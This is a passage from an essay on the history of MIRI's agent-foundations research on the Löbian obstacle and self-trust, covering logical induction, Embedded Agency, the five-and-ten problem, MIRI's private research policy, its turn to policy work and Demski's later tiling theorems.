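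The obstacle therefore helped bring in this money only to the extent that it led to logical induction. Soares explains in his comments that one 2016 paper gave a way to make probabilities respect logical relations between statements, and another gave a way to make them follow observed patterns, such as the frequency of each digit in π. The obvious methods for these two aims conflicted, and logical induction came from trying to combine their advantages. This account does not mention self-trust, but elsewhere in the comments Soares describes logical induction as a success in MIRI's effort to find probabilistic methods that avoid the paradoxes of self-reference.

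### *Embedded Agency*

MIRI began to broaden its research before the larger grant arrived. In May 2016 it announced a second agenda, on machine learning, and in 2017 it started another programme, on new research directions. According to MIRI (2017), it had wanted since 2015 to run several programmes once it could support a larger team, and it went ahead because its view of the strategic situation had changed. MIRI also continued its work on agent foundations.

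*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), which began as a series of posts in 2018, reorganised that work around agents that are part of the world they act on. Such an agent is smaller than its environment, is made of the same kind of material, and has to reason about itself. The 2013 tiling report had included a similar demand, the naturalistic principle, as one of three requirements. *Embedded Agency* made it the starting point for the whole subject.

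Demski and Garrabrant divide the subject into decision theory, models of the world, robust delegation and subsystem alignment (how to keep an agent's parts from working against one another). In their scheme, the obstacle had become one part of robust delegation, the much broader problem of how an agent can build a more intelligent successor and trust it to pursue the first agent's goals. Robust delegation also includes two problems that don't involve proofs, which are how the successor can learn what the first agent wants and how to make it accept correction.

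In the part on decision theory, Löb's theorem also causes trouble for an agent that has no successor. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so is worth more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing".

1. If the agent finds a proof of P, it takes the $5.
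2. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because a conditional with a false premise is true.
3. The agent's logic can prove this, so it proves "if P is provable, then P".
4. By Löb's theorem, it proves P.

Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Decision theorists would have run into Löb's theorem here even if nobody had asked how agents can trust their successors.

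### Private research and a missing paper

In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) announced that MIRI would keep most of its new results private by default. One reason was that ideas for making AI safe might also make it more powerful. He also wrote that researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about publication, and that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time and seemed to help those outsiders little. Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism.

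In the 2017 programme, MIRI built software to test its ideas. One aim was to find a new basis for AI, easier to understand than gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks. The programme grew out of ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Its researchers often thought about their code in terms of type theory, the study of how programming languages classify data and functions.

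Some of the earlier work on self-trust may have contributed to this programme. Fallenstein began the programme's predecessor in about 2015, the year of the HOL4 paper. In April 2016, MIRI held a workshop on self-reference, type theory and formal verification, and later that year it sought a researcher to study reflection in type theory. But Soares does not say that the obstacle led to the new programme, and MIRI kept the technical details private.

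Soares reported that he had found a solution to the original tiling problem while working on something else, and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually". In its fundraising appeal that year, MIRI (2018) described several of its recent public results as small compared with this forthcoming paper. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, a list of posts on the subject that runs to May 2025, does not include the paper. Demski and colleagues were still trying to prove satisfactory tiling theorems in 2025. Without the paper, outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem Soares had solved.

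### From technical research to policy

In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), MIRI reported limited progress on the research it had begun in 2017. MIRI (2020) quoted Soares's judgment that this research had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. In its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), MIRI said it would scale this work back and look for other approaches.

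This was not a judgement on the older research in agent foundations. Of its public results that year, MIRI found Garrabrant's *Cartesian Frames* and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's *Infra-Bayesianism* most interesting, and both are mathematical theories of agents and their environments. In 2021 and 2022, MIRI supported agent foundations and the 2017 programme on a smaller scale while its leaders searched for a more promising plan.

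MIRI (2024) then announced a shift towards policy and public outreach. One reader welcomed the change because AI was advancing so fast that technical research seemed very unlikely to solve the alignment problem in time, but wondered whether staff hired for technical work would have the right skills for the new work.

Demski announced on 8 August 2024 that they were leaving MIRI and looking for funding. *Seeking Collaborators* explains that by November Demski was continuing the tiling research without funding, inviting donations from readers and recruiting collaborators through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. Participants would work ten hours a week from January to April 2025. The later theorems on trust in a successor's decisions therefore come from a much smaller effort outside MIRI.

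### Which research came from the obstacle

Two of MIRI's documents allow a rough estimate of how much of its published research concerned self-trust. The part of the 2014 agenda that covers reliable agent designs cites 14 papers and reports from 2013 to 2015 by MIRI researchers and their collaborators. Soares's 2016 comments cite 12 from 2014 to 2016. Two works appear in both, so the total is 24.

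Eight of the 24, or a third, are mainly about how an agent can trust its own later reasoning or a successor's. The share is seven of fourteen in the agenda but only two of twelve in the comments. Counting "Logical Induction", for its self-trust theorem, and Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem would bring the total to ten. Both documents deal mainly with agent foundations, so self-trust probably made up less than a third of everything MIRI published from 2013 to 2016.

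Parametric polymorphism, model polymorphism and Demski's tiling theorems all came directly from attempts to overcome the obstacle and let agents trust similar successors. Few people have used these results for any other purpose.

The work on cooperating programs answers a question from game theory. Soares called Löb's theorem a strange tool for this, but said it had provided the answer. Reflective oracles had similarly helped with the problem of finding players whose beliefs allow for what the other players actually do. Both results have attracted researchers interested in games, institutions or collusion who do not need a solution to the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle probably contributed to these results mainly by making MIRI's researchers familiar with the necessary logic.

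Logical induction falls between these cases. MIRI's researchers wanted a reasoner that could handle self-reference, and they proved a theorem about self-trust. But they also wanted it to learn from patterns in mathematics, a problem with a longer history. They might well have found the algorithm without the obstacle, though perhaps with less attention to what an inductor believes about itself.

Most of these researchers would also probably not have worked on machine learning at MIRI otherwise. Soares thought that the institute could add less there, because many capable people already worked in that field. They would more likely have worked on another problem from the 2014 agenda. Open Philanthropy judged that funding MIRI generally did not draw researchers away from places where they would do more good. Some participants gave up little other work to study the obstacle. Herreshoff and Barasz,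 for example, worked at Google when they attended the first workshop. Others, such as Fallenstein and Kumar, gave up more because they spent years on the subject.

### Deep learning, money and strategy

Self-trust had already become a smaller part of MIRI's workshops in 2015, a year before the machine learning agenda and the first Open Philanthropy grant, so neither can explain that change. A more likely cause is that researchers were making progress on other problems in agent foundations. Soares, for example, described the problem of extending probability theory to mathematical statements as surprisingly tractable.

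In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers broadly agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Soares instead concluded from deep learning's progress that MIRI should quickly look for an alternative, because systems built on deep learning would be too hard to understand.

Money let MIRI pursue several programmes at once. It spent $1.65 million in 2015 and $2.1 million in 2017, expected to spend about $3.5 million in 2018, and projected about $6.8 million for 2020. The obstacle's share of the work shrank as the budget grew, so a lack of money is a poor explanation for why MIRI did less on it. Demski's work, by contrast, continued after 2024 with little or no funding.

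### How the participants judged the work

In the 2018 update, Soares listed the obstacle among MIRI's contributions under "early statements of subproblems", beside the problem of making AI accept correction. The list also includes model polymorphism among many smaller results, while logical induction has its own entry. Soares valued logical induction because nobody had previously known, even in principle, how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts. He did not expect anyone in machine learning to use it.

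Soares called this kind of progress "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, said in the same update that MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane" without this idea, but that she thought MIRI had a fighting chance with it. The standard is hard for outsiders to apply because it depends largely on the researchers' own sense of how confused they used to be. Soares acknowledged that the case rested mostly on abstract arguments, with few practical demonstrations.

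In 2016, Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of Open Philanthropy's advisers about MIRI's work, though he doubted that self-trust was an important safety problem.

Before the 2016 reviews, Yudkowsky told Open Philanthropy that the complicated mathematics in MIRI's papers was a sign of "flailing around". He said that methods that would work in a real AI would probably have very simple cores, and that most of the benefit for now came from stating problems clearly enough for others to see that they were open. By this standard, the most useful part of the work on self-trust may be the 2013 description of the obstacle rather than the elaborate constructions that followed.
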